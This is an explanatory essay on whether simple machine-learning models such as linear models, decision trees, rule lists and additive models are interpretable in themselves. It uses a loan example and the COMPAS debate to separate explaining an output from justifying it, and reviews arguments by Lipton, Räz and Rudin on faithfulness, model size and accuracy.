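# Are simple models interpretable in themselves, and how does explaining an output differ from justifying it?

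## Simple models, and what explaining and justifying them mean

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model's outputs depend on its inputs. Most concerns about it involve large neural networks, whose calculations run through too many layers for anyone to follow. By contrast, researchers have long held that a person can understand a short decision tree, a short list of rules or a linear model with a few weights by reading it, and some companies choose such models for that reason. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, gave interpretability as a motive for building its credit models with logistic regression, a close relative of the linear model.

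Someone may be able to read a simple model without understanding it. Even someone who understands it perfectly may still wonder whether its output was right, and answering that requires justifying the output as well as explaining it.

### Models as functions

A trained model is a function that takes inputs and returns an output. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, describes how a developer builds one. The developer starts with a dataset of examples, each of which pairs an input x with the correct output y. For a lender, each example might be a past loan, where x is what the lender knew about the borrower and y is whether the borrower repaid. A learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that the model's form leaves unspecified, until the function f gives values f(x) close to the correct y. The developer then checks f on examples not used to build it.

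Räz asks only how well a person grasps f itself, that is, what comes out for what goes in. He sets aside other things that "understanding the model" can mean, such as knowing how training produced it, how it works internally, or whether it captures something true about borrowers. He focuses on f because nobody can say why a model behaves as it does without first knowing, to some extent, how it behaves.

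### Linear models, decision trees and rule lists

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results:

f(X) = β + w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₙXₙ

Here X₁ to Xₙ are the inputs, w₁ to wₙ their weights, and β a fixed starting amount. A simple loan model might be: score = 20 + 0.05 × monthly income in euros − 30 × number of recent defaults (failures to repay a debt as agreed), with a loan for anyone who scores 80 or more. An applicant with 2,000 euros a month and one default scores 20 + 100 − 30 = 90 and gets the loan. Another 100 euros of monthly income adds 5 points for every applicant, whatever their income, and another 600 euros offsets one default. For Räz, the most distinctive feature of linear models is that the same change in an input has the same effect everywhere, so anyone who knows how the model behaves at one point knows how it behaves at all of them. Logistic regression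 adds an S-shaped curve that turns the weighted sum into a probability.

A decision tree reaches its output by a sequence of tests on the input. Each answer leads either to another test or to a leaf, an end point that gives the output. The following invented example, the loan tree, has two tests:

- Does the applicant have two or more recent defaults? If yes, refuse. If no, go on to the income test.
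- Does the applicant earn at least 1,200 euros a month? If yes, grant. If no, refuse.

For an applicant who earns 1,100 euros a month and has no defaults, the answer to the first test is no, which leads to the income test. The answer there is also no, because 1,100 is less than 1,200, so the applicant reaches a leaf marked "refuse". The sequence of tests an applicant goes through to reach a leaf is called a path.

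A tree is a function too, although it looks nothing like the linear formula. Its tests divide all possible applicants into regions, one for each leaf, and everyone in a region gets the same output. Räz writes this as f(x) = Σ cᵢ · I(x ∈ Rᵢ), where cᵢ is the output for region Rᵢ and I equals 1 if the applicant belongs to that region and 0 otherwise. The loan tree has three regions:

| Region | Recent defaults | Monthly income | Output |
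|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | two or more | any | refuse |
| R₂ | none or one | at least 1,200 euros | grant |
| R₃ | none or one | below 1,200 euros | refuse |

The applicant with 1,100 euros falls into R₃.

A bank could draw up such a tree by hand, but usually an algorithm builds it from data. In the common procedure that Räz describes (CART, for "classification and regression trees"), the algorithm tries every input and every cut-off that occurs in the data, keeps the split that leaves the smallest error, and repeats the search within each resulting part. It then prunes branches, giving up some accuracy for a smaller tree. If the loan tree was built this way, 1,200 euros is just the cut-off that fitted the past loans best, and the finished tree doesn't show whether 1,150 euros fitted them almost as well.

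Räz thinks that people grasp trees and linear models in quite different ways, and the two loan models support this. In the loan tree, earning another 100 euros a month would get a loan for the applicant refused at 1,100, but it would change nothing for someone who earns 3,000 or for anyone with two defaults. Knowing how a tree behaves in one region therefore doesn't tell the reader how it behaves elsewhere, so the reader has to start with the whole partition and work down to the individual regions.

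Each form also handles some patterns badly. Suppose the sensible policy is to refuse anyone who owes more than they earn. A linear model captures this with one subtraction, but a tree can only compare one input at a time with a fixed number, so it has to approximate the diagonal line between the two groups with a staircase of small steps. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) warns that a tree fitted to this kind of boundary may predict well, and a person can trace every path in it, yet its many if-then rules are about as informative to a human reader as the weights of a neural network.

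A rule list is an ordered list of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies gives the output. The loan tree translates directly into one: if the applicant has two or more recent defaults, refuse; otherwise, if monthly income is at least 1,200 euros, grant; otherwise, refuse. If the first two rules were swapped, an applicant with three defaults and 2,000 euros a month would get a loan. A reader therefore cannot interpret the income rule on its own, because it is used only when the default rule does not apply. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) concludes that an explanation of why a later rule gave the output must also cover why no earlier rule did ("XAI" is short for explainable artificial intelligence).

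### Lipton's senses of transparency

Lipton complained in 2016 that papers called their models interpretable without defining the term. He divided transparency, which means understanding how a model works, into separate properties of a model.

Simulatability concerns the model as a whole. A person should be able to take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. The loan tree meets this standard easily, since tracing the applicant took two comparisons. Lipton noted that a tree can be measured by its total size or by the length of a single path through it. The loan tree has five nodes (two tests and three leaves), and no applicant meets more than two tests. In bigger trees, the total size can far exceed the path length. Lipton doubted that trees, rule lists or linear models are interpretable at every size.

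Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning of its own, as "monthly income of at least 1,200 euros" does. If the second test instead used a "behavioural index" that a data company had computed from fifty other variables, the tree would be just as short and easy to trace, but the person tracing it would not know what the test measured. Lipton also warned against trusting weights that look meaningful. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy and weak immunity.

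Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training settles on a unique solution, even on unseen data. Lipton contrasted this with deep neural networks, whose training worked impressively in practice, but nobody could guarantee in advance that it would work on a new problem.

Later papers kept Lipton's three terms but changed the meaning of the last, algorithmic transparency. In *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020), it means that the user understands the procedure by which the model generates its output. The paper's example is a method that finds the most similar known case and copies its class. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) likewise applies the term to an open mathematical process from input to output. Both definitions drop the reference to training. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence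 (XAI)* (2019) goes further and treats any simulatable model as also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That cannot hold under Lipton's original meaning, because anyone can simulate the loan tree without learning anything about the procedure that chose 1,200 euros.

### One output, the whole model, and explanations made afterwards

The refused applicant wants an explanation of one output of the loan tree. The field calls this local explainability. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), illustrates the term with almost the same case, "Why did my loan get rejected?", and notes that an answer does not lead to an understanding of the system. A regulator who suspects unfair treatment needs a global view of what the model does across all applicants. The applicant's path through the tree does not show that two defaults rule out a loan at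 any income, which may be what the regulator is looking for. The local and global views are closer in the linear model, because the same weights produce every score.

Interpretability is intrinsic when it comes from the model's own form. A post hoc explanation is produced afterwards by a separate method, often using a simpler approximation. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2018) divides the field this way, according to when the interpretability is obtained, and classifies decision trees, rule-based models and linear models as intrinsically interpretable.

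The same kinds of model are also used post hoc, to approximate more complicated ones. *Fairwashing* (2019) describes two such uses. To explain a whole opaque model, an analyst looks for a decision tree that approximates it well. To explain one outcome, the analyst looks for a linear model that approximates the opaque model near that input. Suppose the bank actually decides with a neural network, and an analyst later fits the loan tree to the network's decisions and finds that the two agree for 95 applicants in 100. The tree may refuse an applicant because of "income below 1,200" when the network refused the same person for a different reason. The degree to which an explanation matches what the model really did is usually called faithfulness. If the loan tree itself makes the decision, there is no second model for it to misrepresent, and this is much of the appeal of simple models.

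Lipton called the division useful but "not absolute", because some post hoc techniques try to work out what a model's parameters do, and he counted that as a form of transparency. Researchers also use the terms differently. Mucsányi and colleagues reserve "explainability" for the post hoc kind. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, separates "interpretable" from "explainable" models in much the same way and counts logistic regression as interpretable. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what the field can learn from philosophy and psychology, treats interpretability and explainability as the same thing.

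### Two questions about the loan tree

Suppose that the loan tree itself decides, and that the bank sends the refused applicant a copy of it.

Some people think that reading a simple model like the loan tree is enough to understand it, because the model is its own explanation and the path through it explains any single output. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) describes this view and argues against it. The loan tree suits the view about as well as any model could, since it has only two tests and uses plain words throughout. Even so, it still has to be shown that the path mentions only what the refusal depended on, and that people who read such a tree form correct beliefs about it.

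If the statement "your income was below 1,200" is true and the applicant understands it completely, it is a good explanation of the refusal, because it gives what actually produced the output. Whether it also shows that the refusal was right is a separate question. A justification consists of good reasons for believing an output or acting on it, whether or not those reasons produced it. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) contrasts good reasons with actual reasons, which may or may not coincide. Philosophers draw a related distinction between the reason that moved someone to act and a reason that counts in favour of the act.

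To justify the refusal, the bank would need reasons that are not in the tree, such as records showing that borrowers with incomes below 1,200 euros often fail to repay, or grounds for thinking that an income cut-off treats people fairly. A reason can also justify the refusal without explaining it. If a loan officer learns that the applicant's employer is about to close, that is a fair reason to refuse, but the tree has no test for it, so it cannot have produced the output.

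Authors use "explanation" and "justification" inconsistently. Miller remarks that several terms around explanation "seem to be used interchangeably", sometimes within a single article. Following a survey by Biran and Cotton (2017), *Explanation and justification in machine learning*, he defines a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how the decision was made. In *Asking Why in AI*, an explanation is commonly "a reason or justification" for an action or belief, which merges the two. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), a study of reason-giving in law, treats explanation as one part of justification, with the rest being an account of why the decision is right and just. Górski wants the legal "right to explanation" to cover a legal justification as well, so on his reading a bank that reported only the income test would not have given a full explanation.

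Authors who distinguish explanation from justification may still use "justification" for different things. Biran and McKeown (2017), in *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, generate justifications for single predictions, to help people without technical training decide whether a prediction is accurate. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) applies the term to the use of a model on everyone it might affect. A bank could justify its use of the loan tree in this second sense, with good evidence that the tree is reliable and fair across all its applicants, and still have the wrong income on file for the applicant it refused.

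## The view that a small model is its own explanation

When a bank decides with the loan tree, anyone who reads the tree is reading the procedure that produced the decision. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that readable models provide their own explanations, and that these explanations are faithful to what the model computes. She contrasts them with "black boxes", which are either too complicated for anyone to understand or secret because a company owns them. For decisions that deeply affect people's lives, such as bail, parole and medical treatment, she therefore wants organisations to use a readable model from the start instead of explaining a black box afterwards.

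*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) gives a reason for singling out high-stakes decisions. Machine learning developed around tasks such as recognising handwriting and placing online advertisements, where a mistake does little harm. In a bail decision, even one false positive may be unacceptable.

### Why a second model must be wrong somewhere

Rudin criticizes post hoc explanations in which a second, simpler model imitates an opaque one. If the simple model matched the opaque one completely, a bank could discard the opaque model and use the simple one to judge applicants. So if the bank still needs the opaque model, the two must differ for some applicants, and the explanation is false for those applicants. Rudin reasons that if the models agree in 90 per cent of cases, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and anyone who doesn't know which tenth can't trust any of them.

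The bank can partly address this point by running both models on the applicant and checking that both refuse. But two models can give the same output for different reasons, and Rudin considers this the more important problem. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS that included race, then accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well use age and criminal history, which correlate with race in the data, and not race itself. A second model could then predict the scores fairly well from race even though COMPAS performs a different calculation. She would call such models "summaries of predictions" rather than "explanations".

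Fitting the second model around a single applicant does not remove the difficulty. As Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) explain in *Justifiability and AI*, a straight line can touch a curve at one point but cannot stay close to it everywhere. In their example, a linear approximation made for Steve, a refused applicant, therefore has different weights from one made for Stacey, another applicant. Neither set of weights is the rule that the opaque model applies to both.

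Some statements about an opaque model can still be true. The bank could rerun its neural network with another 100 euros of income for the applicant. If the output changes to "grant", it is true that another 100 euros would have secured the loan, although the bank learns little from this about other applicants. Rudin discusses such counterfactual explanations and finds them insufficient for high-stakes decisions, partly because the person deciding often has to combine the output with facts that the model never received. COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, so judges have to allow for that themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know about this omission, which they would see directly in a model they could read.

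People also make fewer mistakes when they fill in the inputs of a small model. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors. Rudin points out that if 1 per cent of the entries contain a typing error, more than half of the questionnaires will have at least one. With exactly 130 independent entries, the figure is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 per cent. With three entries, it is about 3 per cent.

She sets COMPAS beside a rule list that an algorithm called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida:

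- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, the list and COMPAS have similar rates of true and false positives. But experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and Rudin says its documentation suggests that people could read it if the company published it. The result therefore shows that four lines can replace a long, secret questionnaire, but it does not compare them with a complicated model trained on the same data. For that comparison, she relies on other studies of reoffending, in which standard and interpretable methods were about equally accurate.

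### How people grasp a linear model and a tree

Faithfulness guarantees that the reader has the right model, but how the reader comes to understand it depends on the model's form. Räz describes two separate ways this can happen.

Because a change in one input of a linear model, f(X) = β + w₁X₁ + … + wₙXₙ, has the same effect everywhere, a person can work out the whole model from a few trials. Take the linear loan model from earlier, and suppose that someone knows it is linear but not its numbers:

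- An applicant with 2,000 euros a month and one default scores 90.
- With 2,100 euros the score is 95, so each euro is worth 0.05 points.
- With 2,000 euros and no default the score is 120, so a default costs 30 points.

The starting amount must then be 90 − 100 + 30 = 20, and the formula is complete. Räz calls this local-to-global inference and says that people grasp linear models from the bottom up.

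In the same three trials on the loan tree, all three applicants get a loan, so someone who generalised from them would wrongly conclude that neither income nor defaults matter. The tree's formula, f(x) = Σ cᵢ · I(x ∈ Rᵢ), does not relate one region's output to another's, so the reader has to understand the tree from the top down, starting with how it divides up the applicants.

The tree diagram makes the division easy to understand. A tree produces its regions by splitting repeatedly, so the answers along a path always describe the region at its end, whereas an arbitrary partition of applicants into rectangles could be very awkward to describe. The reader can also ignore any input the tree never tests. If the bank holds 200 facts about each applicant and the loan tree uses two, only those two matter. Räz limits these points to small trees.

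He also looked for a mathematical property shared by linear models and small trees that might explain why people find both readable. Small trees are in general not linear, continuous or monotone (a monotone function never switches between rising and falling). The only functions that belong to both families are constants, which give everyone the same output. "Readable" therefore covers at least two kinds of understanding. Rudin can accept this, since she thinks interpretability differs between domains and has no all-purpose definition. Like her, Räz would choose a global grasp of a model over local explanations of an opaque one, if other things, including accuracy, were equal.

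### Additive models

A linear model is often too rigid. If it uses age to predict reoffending, the predicted score has to change by the same amount with every year of age, whereas a realistic score would fall with age and then level off. Additive models allow this by replacing each weight with a curve:

f(X) = α + f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + … + fₙ(Xₙ)

Backfitting, a common procedure for fitting the curves, starts from a rough guess for each one. It adjusts each curve to the data in turn, holding the others fixed, and repeats this until the curves stop changing.

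Additive models keep part of what makes linear models easy to understand. If an applicant's monthly income rises from 1,000 to 1,100 euros, the score changes by f₁(1,100) − f₁(1,000), whatever the applicant's defaults, age or debts. But a rise from 3,000 to 3,100 euros may change the score by a different amount, so one trial doesn't reveal the effect of income at every level, as it would in a linear model. The reader needs the whole income curve, but can study it separately from the other curves. Räz describes understanding such a model as a process with two stages. The formula shows that the contributions add up, and a plot of each curve shows what each contribution is.

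However, an additive model cannot represent interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. Developers often add terms for pairs of inputs, fᵢⱼ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ), which they display as contour plots or heat maps. With 20 inputs there are 190 possible pairs, although a model can omit most of them.

Readers can learn very little from a plot even when it is perfectly faithful. Koike (2026) observes in *BAM* that the pairwise terms that popular methods learn tend to have irregular contours and sharp local jumps, so practitioners can neither interpret them nor check them against domain knowledge. His own models restrict every term to a single smooth hill or valley over two inputs. In a model of who survived the Titanic, one of the three terms is a hill over women in first class. A reader who knows that these women were more likely to survive can check the term at a glance.

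### Finding a small tree

The usual CART procedure chooses one split at a time without looking ahead. Suppose a lender in a resort region lends to equal numbers of beach staff and ski staff, with half of each group's payments due in summer and half in winter. Beach staff miss the winter payments and ski staff miss the summer ones. Splitting the payments by job leaves half of each group missed, and so does splitting them by season. Neither split improves the predictions on its own, so CART may begin with an irrelevant one, although job and season together predict every payment correctly. Rudin says that step-by-step methods like this might use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy.

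The alternative is to score whole trees. Hu, Rudin and Seltzer, in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019), look for the tree that minimises

error + λ × number of leaves

where the error is the fraction of training examples that the tree gets wrong, and λ (lambda) is a penalty that the developer sets for each leaf. With λ = 0.01, two candidate trees might compare as follows:

| Leaves | Error | Penalty | Total |
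|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.12 | 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.08 | 20 × 0.01 = 0.20 | 0.28 |

The search selects the tree with the lower total, which here is the small one, even though it makes more mistakes on the training data. A λ of 0.01 means that the developer will accept one more percentage point of error to remove one leaf. Here the 16 extra leaves remove only four points of error, or a quarter of a point each. If the developer set λ below 0.0025, the large tree would have the lower total. By setting λ, the developer therefore decides how much accuracy to give up for a smaller tree. In the resort example, with λ = 0.01, a single leaf that gives everyone the same prediction scores 0.51, one split scores 0.52, and the full tree with four leaves scores 0.04. Because the first split raises the score, a search has to continue past it to find the full tree.

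Many other methods fix a maximum depth, meaning the longest path allowed, and minimise the error within it. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) argues for the penalty instead, because nobody knows the best depth in advance and two trees of the same depth can have very different numbers of leaves. A tree with at most five tests on any path can have up to 32 leaves.

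Checking every possible tree would take far too long, so the algorithms use proofs to rule out most of them. For example, suppose a group of applicants makes up a fraction s of the data. Predicting the group's more common outcome for everyone in it is wrong for at most half of them, so splitting the group can reduce the error by at most s/2. The split also adds at least one leaf, which carries a penalty of λ. The reduction in error can offset that penalty only if s is at least 2λ. With λ = 0.01 and 1,000 past loans, the search can skip splits of any group smaller than 20. Using shortcuts like this, CORELS found the best rule list for the Broward County data in under a minute.

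Researchers disagree about how well these methods work on large datasets. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, writes that these methods find accurate, sparse trees within seconds or minutes, even for large datasets. Upadhya and Cohen (2025), in *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching*, say that methods seeking the best tree typically scale poorly to large datasets and often need someone to divide continuous inputs, such as income, into bands first. Upadhya and Cohen also mention newer methods that find a nearly optimal tree in less time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, a comparison of 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets, found that models designed to be sparse took significantly longer to train.

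Upadhya and Cohen shorten trees in another way. An ordinary tree tests whether an input is above a fixed number. Theirs passes the input through a curve and branches on the result, so one test can separate middle values from both high and low ones. On a small artificial dataset, their tree needed two splits, while an ordinary tree needed six. The reader has fewer tests to follow but has to study a plot for each one.

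### Do simple models cost accuracy?

A common objection to Rudin is that readable models predict less well. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics*, a review article, says that intrinsically explainable algorithms cannot adequately model many interesting real-world problems. It cites Watson and colleagues' argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. The statistician Leo Breiman, one of the creators of CART, had already given decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction in 2001.

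Rudin answers that Breiman was judging the wrong models. His simple models were linear models, which she considers too rigid, and CART trees, which she considers badly optimised. She calls a model simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. This includes additive models and optimised trees, which predict much better than those Breiman judged.

She also has a theoretical reply, which starts from an observation of Breiman's own. He noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well, and he called this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film by Akira Kurosawa. The Rashomon set for a dataset is the set of all models whose error is close to the best achievable:

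Rashomon set = {f : error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε}

If the best model is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong in at most 11 per cent. Rudin argues that when the set is large and varied, it probably contains some simple models. She illustrates this with polynomials, the functions built from powers of x. A wiggly polynomial of high degree has many slightly different functions around it, some of them smoother. If all the functions within a large enough distance of it are about equally accurate, a polynomial of lower degree is probably among them.

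Noise in the outcomes makes such sets of models large. Two borrowers may look identical in the bank's records, yet one loses a job and defaults. No model that uses only those records can predict both outcomes correctly. A more complicated model can fit the chance events in past loans, but these do not repeat, so it does worse on new applicants. The developer then has to use simpler models, many of which perform about equally well. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) reports proofs, for specific cases, that noisy processes tend to produce many good models.

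This theory gives a developer a reason to look for a simple, accurate model, but it does not guarantee one. Rudin's conditions are that there is enough noise and that the simpler kind of model can approximate the complicated kind well. Her practical examples come from noisy problems. Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scoring at Fair Isaac (now FICO), told Breiman in 2001 that a readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same data. Breiman thought this was an exception. In 2018 FICO asked competition entrants to build an opaque credit model and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well, and an additive model won one of the prizes.

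She adds that comparisons on a fixed dataset can understate the value of readable models. Her team worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City, including manhole fires and explosions, from records dating back to the nineteenth century. The algorithms they tried differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent. But the power company's engineers could read the logistic regression models, and their comments helped the team find errors in the data. Correcting these errors improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm had.

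Recent comparisons have mixed results. Koike tested linear models, additive models with and without pairwise terms, and his own restricted BAM models on six datasets. Two of the datasets, diabetes and bike hire, show how much the results depend on the data. The measure for diabetes is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and for bike hire it is the typical size of the error.

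| Model | Diabetes (higher is better) | Bike hire (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic | 0.825 | 141.9 |
| Additive | 0.829 | 99.8 |
| BAM, 15 terms | 0.824 | 66.0 |
| Additive with pairs | 0.831 | 49.4 |

The simplest model performs almost as well as the more complex ones on the diabetes data. On the bike data, the additive model has twice the error of the version with pairwise terms, probably because of strong interactions. BAM closes about two thirds of that gap with terms that are easy to understand at a glance. However, Koike trained BAM ten times for each test and kept the best run, while the other methods ran largely on default settings.

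*XNNTab* (2025) compares readable models with opaque ones on seven datasets, using a score with a maximum of 1. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.782, a decision tree 0.787, and XGBoost, an opaque method that combines many trees, 0.815. On another, the three scored 0.224, 0.448 and 0.638 respectively. The paper's own model almost matched XGBoost on that second dataset, with 0.634, but it is a neural network with an added layer of interpretable features, so it is far from small. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly when the dataset is small, but lose accuracy when interactions among several inputs dominate, which broadly agrees with Koike's results.

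Readable models often lose little accuracy on noisy tables of data, but sometimes they lose a lot, and it is hard to know in advance which will happen. For tasks that sort cases into two classes, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found no stable ranking among the readable methods. The measurable features of a dataset did not reliably predict which method would do best, so a developer has to try several.

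This matters for two legal rules that Rudin has suggested. The first would ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The second, weaker rule would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Either rule would let a hospital use an opaque model that saved more patients, so she and Watson's group disagree less than their slogans imply. She objects to assuming that the opaque model is better without having tried to build an interpretable one. As of 2018, she had not yet encountered a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box.

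The Rashomon effect also limits what a reader can learn from a small model. Suppose a second tree tests years in the current job instead of income and is exactly as accurate as the loan tree. The two could disagree about the applicant who earns 1,100 euros. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, stresses that models with indistinguishable accuracy can process the data in substantially different ways, and *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) defines the effect partly by the lack of evidence for preferring one account over another. The loan tree would still explain the refusal faithfully, because it is the tree that the bank used. But the applicant could not learn from it why the bank used that tree, when an equally accurate one might have granted the loan. Rudin sees the choice as an advantage, since experts can pick the model that makes most sense to them. *Towards the Formalization of a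 Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) proposes searching systematically among the equally accurate models for ones that are also fair and protect privacy.

### Images, text and language models

Rudin limits the scope of the Rashomon argument by separating noisy problems from those where the input determines the answer, such as whether a photograph contains a chair. She puts computer vision and language in the second group and accepts that enormous neural networks dominate both. Where there is little noise, there may be far fewer equally good models, and so less reason to expect that one of them is simple.

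Her distinction fits the photograph better than it fits a language model. A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, and the same opening words can continue in many ways, so the outcome is noisy by her definition. Her other condition better explains why small models fail here. Nobody has found a rule list or an additive model that approximates what a large language model does.

For images, Rudin has proposed building readable steps into the network itself. She describes a bird-recognition network that compares parts of a new photograph with parts of photographs it was trained on. It might match a bird's head, throat and feathers to those of a clay-coloured sparrow, and it then adds up the weighted similarities to reach its answer. Because the network uses these similarities in its calculation, they are faithful in a way that a post hoc explanation is not. Such networks have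 been about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were derived from. But the network also learns what counts as similar. A reader can see that it matched two throats without being able to follow the calculation that made them a match, which is much less than a reader gets from the loan tree.

Babic and colleagues praise simple models where developers can build them, but say that this is difficult for text and images. They add that an equally accurate simple model may not exist, and consider this worry particularly pressing for large foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. One sign that such a simple model exists is that a few underlying quantities can summarise the data the complicated model learned from. This is often possible, but the quantities are hard to find.

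## The view that interpretability is lost as any model grows

Rudin's simple models fit on an index card, but a bank could build a decision tree with a thousand leaves or a linear model with ten thousand weights. Some authors therefore think that interpretability depends on a model's size and who reads it, and that no family of models is automatically interpretable.

The loan tree is readable because it has only two tests, so a reader can keep all of it in mind. Faithfulness alone wouldn't make it readable, because an unreadable account can be faithful too. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* points out that a developer can print the contents of a computer's memory after every instruction of any program, or all the weights and intermediate values of a neural network. The printout shows exactly what produced the output, but nobody can understand it except for the most trivial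 problems.

### Large linear models and small neural networks

In *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (KDnuggets, 2015), Lipton questioned whether large linear models in real use are more interpretable than neural networks. He developed the argument a year later, starting with simulatability, which means that a person can work through the whole model in reasonable time. What counts as reasonable is subjective, but because human capacities are limited, he thinks estimates can differ by only several orders of magnitude. Linear models, rule lists and trees have no maximum size, so models of each kind can be too big for anyone to work through. He concludes that none of these kinds of model is intrinsically interpretable, and that a compact neural network could be more transparent than a deep tree or a linear model with very many inputs.

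Suppose that a person needs five seconds for each multiplication. They would then need about 14 hours to work through a linear model with 10,000 inputs for one applicant. A neural network with two inputs, three intermediate units and one output has nine connection weights, so its multiplications take less than a minute. An auditor with a forty-hour week can simulate the linear model, but an applicant with five minutes can't. A model with 100 million weights would take almost 16 years of uninterrupted work, so neither of them could simulate it.

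However, a person can understand something about a model without stepping through its whole calculation. Even with 10,000 inputs, they can look up the weight on income in the linear model and know how another 100 euros would change the result for every applicant. They can't do this with the small network, because its units typically pass on nothing until their own weighted sum rises above zero, so an input can matter for one applicant and make no difference for another. Räz accepts that people may lose their overall grasp of a linear model as the number of inputs rises, but he says the same of every kind of model. He finds it implausible that a linear model becomes completely uninterpretable just because it has too many inputs to draw. Lipton's argument therefore establishes that some networks are easier to simulate than some linear models, but not which kind is easier to understand when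 both are the same size.

### Inputs that make weights hard to read

Lipton's other objection applies even to short models. Neural networks tend to work on nearly raw data, while linear models often need heavily processed inputs to predict as well. He and two colleagues found this with clinical records, where linear models could approach the accuracy of neural networks only with inputs that were hard to interpret.

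For example, suppose the bank replaces monthly income in its linear model with two inputs that it computes from the applicant's bank statements, and leaves everything else as it was:

score = 20 − 0.02 × this month's income + 0.09 × average income over the last three months − 30 × number of recent defaults

Earning another 100 euros this month raises the score by 1 point, although the negative weight on this month's income makes the model seem to penalise people for earning more. That weight removes 2 points, but the extra income also raises the three-month average by about 33 euros, which adds 3. An analyst can rewrite this formula in terms of each month's income, because an average is itself a weighted sum. Each euro earned this month is then worth 0.01 points, and each euro earned in either of the two previous months is worth 0.03. If the bank had used logarithms or ratios instead, the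 rewritten formula would no longer be linear.

Räz grants that processed inputs can compromise interpretability, but he sets this aside as a question about how a model relates to the world. That is fair if the reader only wants to know how the function responds to its inputs. But an applicant knows their payslips, not the processed inputs, so the function itself has become harder for them to understand.

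Rudin's claim that simple models often perform about as well as complicated ones is about structured data with meaningful features, "after preprocessing". If nobody can interpret the preprocessed inputs, the bank keeps the accuracy and the short formula but loses much of the benefit of reading the formula.

### Why following one path survives growth

Each test in a binary tree has two possible answers, so adding a full level doubles the number of leaves. A full tree of depth d, where every path has d tests, has 2ᵈ leaves and 2ᵈ − 1 tests.

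| Depth | Tests in the whole tree | Leaves | Tests for one applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| 6 | 63 | 64 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1,024 | 10 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 1,048,576 | 20 |

Following one path stays easy because each answer rules out half of the remaining leaves. In the tree of depth 10, the first answer reduces 1,024 possible leaves to 512, the second to 256, and the tenth to one. The reader uses 10 tests and can ignore the other 1,013.

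An inspector who wants to understand the whole tree can't skip tests in this way. Suppose the inspector wants to know whether anyone with two recent defaults can get a loan. If the tree tests for defaults at the top, the inspector can rule out half the tree at once. But if that test appears lower down and only on some branches, the inspector has to check every leaf that such an applicant could reach. Reading all 1,024 leaves at thirty seconds each would take about eight and a half hours, and the inspector would still have to combine the results into a general picture.

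Trees built from data are rarely full. For example, 1,000 past loans are too few to put one in each of 1,024 leaves. Still, in the experiments in *ReasonX* (2026), the number of leaves in trees fitted to whole datasets grew exponentially with the maximum depth. Upadhya and Cohen limit their own trees to a depth of six because they think a tree stays interpretable only if its maximum depth is small enough.

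They also point out that additive models differ in that every curve contributes to every output, so an explanation of one output is as long as an explanation of the whole model. A linear model with 200 inputs likewise needs 200 contributions to produce one applicant's score, while a tree with 1,024 leaves needs only ten tests. The refused applicant can therefore still get a short explanation from a large tree, but not from a large linear model unless most of its weights are zero. But the linear model has a single weight for income that applies to everyone, whereas the tree may test income in hundreds of places, with a different effect in each.

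Questions about one applicant are not always easier than questions about the whole model, though. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) examines how hard it is for a computer to find the smallest set of inputs that is enough to determine a tree's output, and shows that this is easier for the whole model than for a single applicant. So even though tracing an applicant's path through the tree is easy, other questions about the same decision may be hard to answer.

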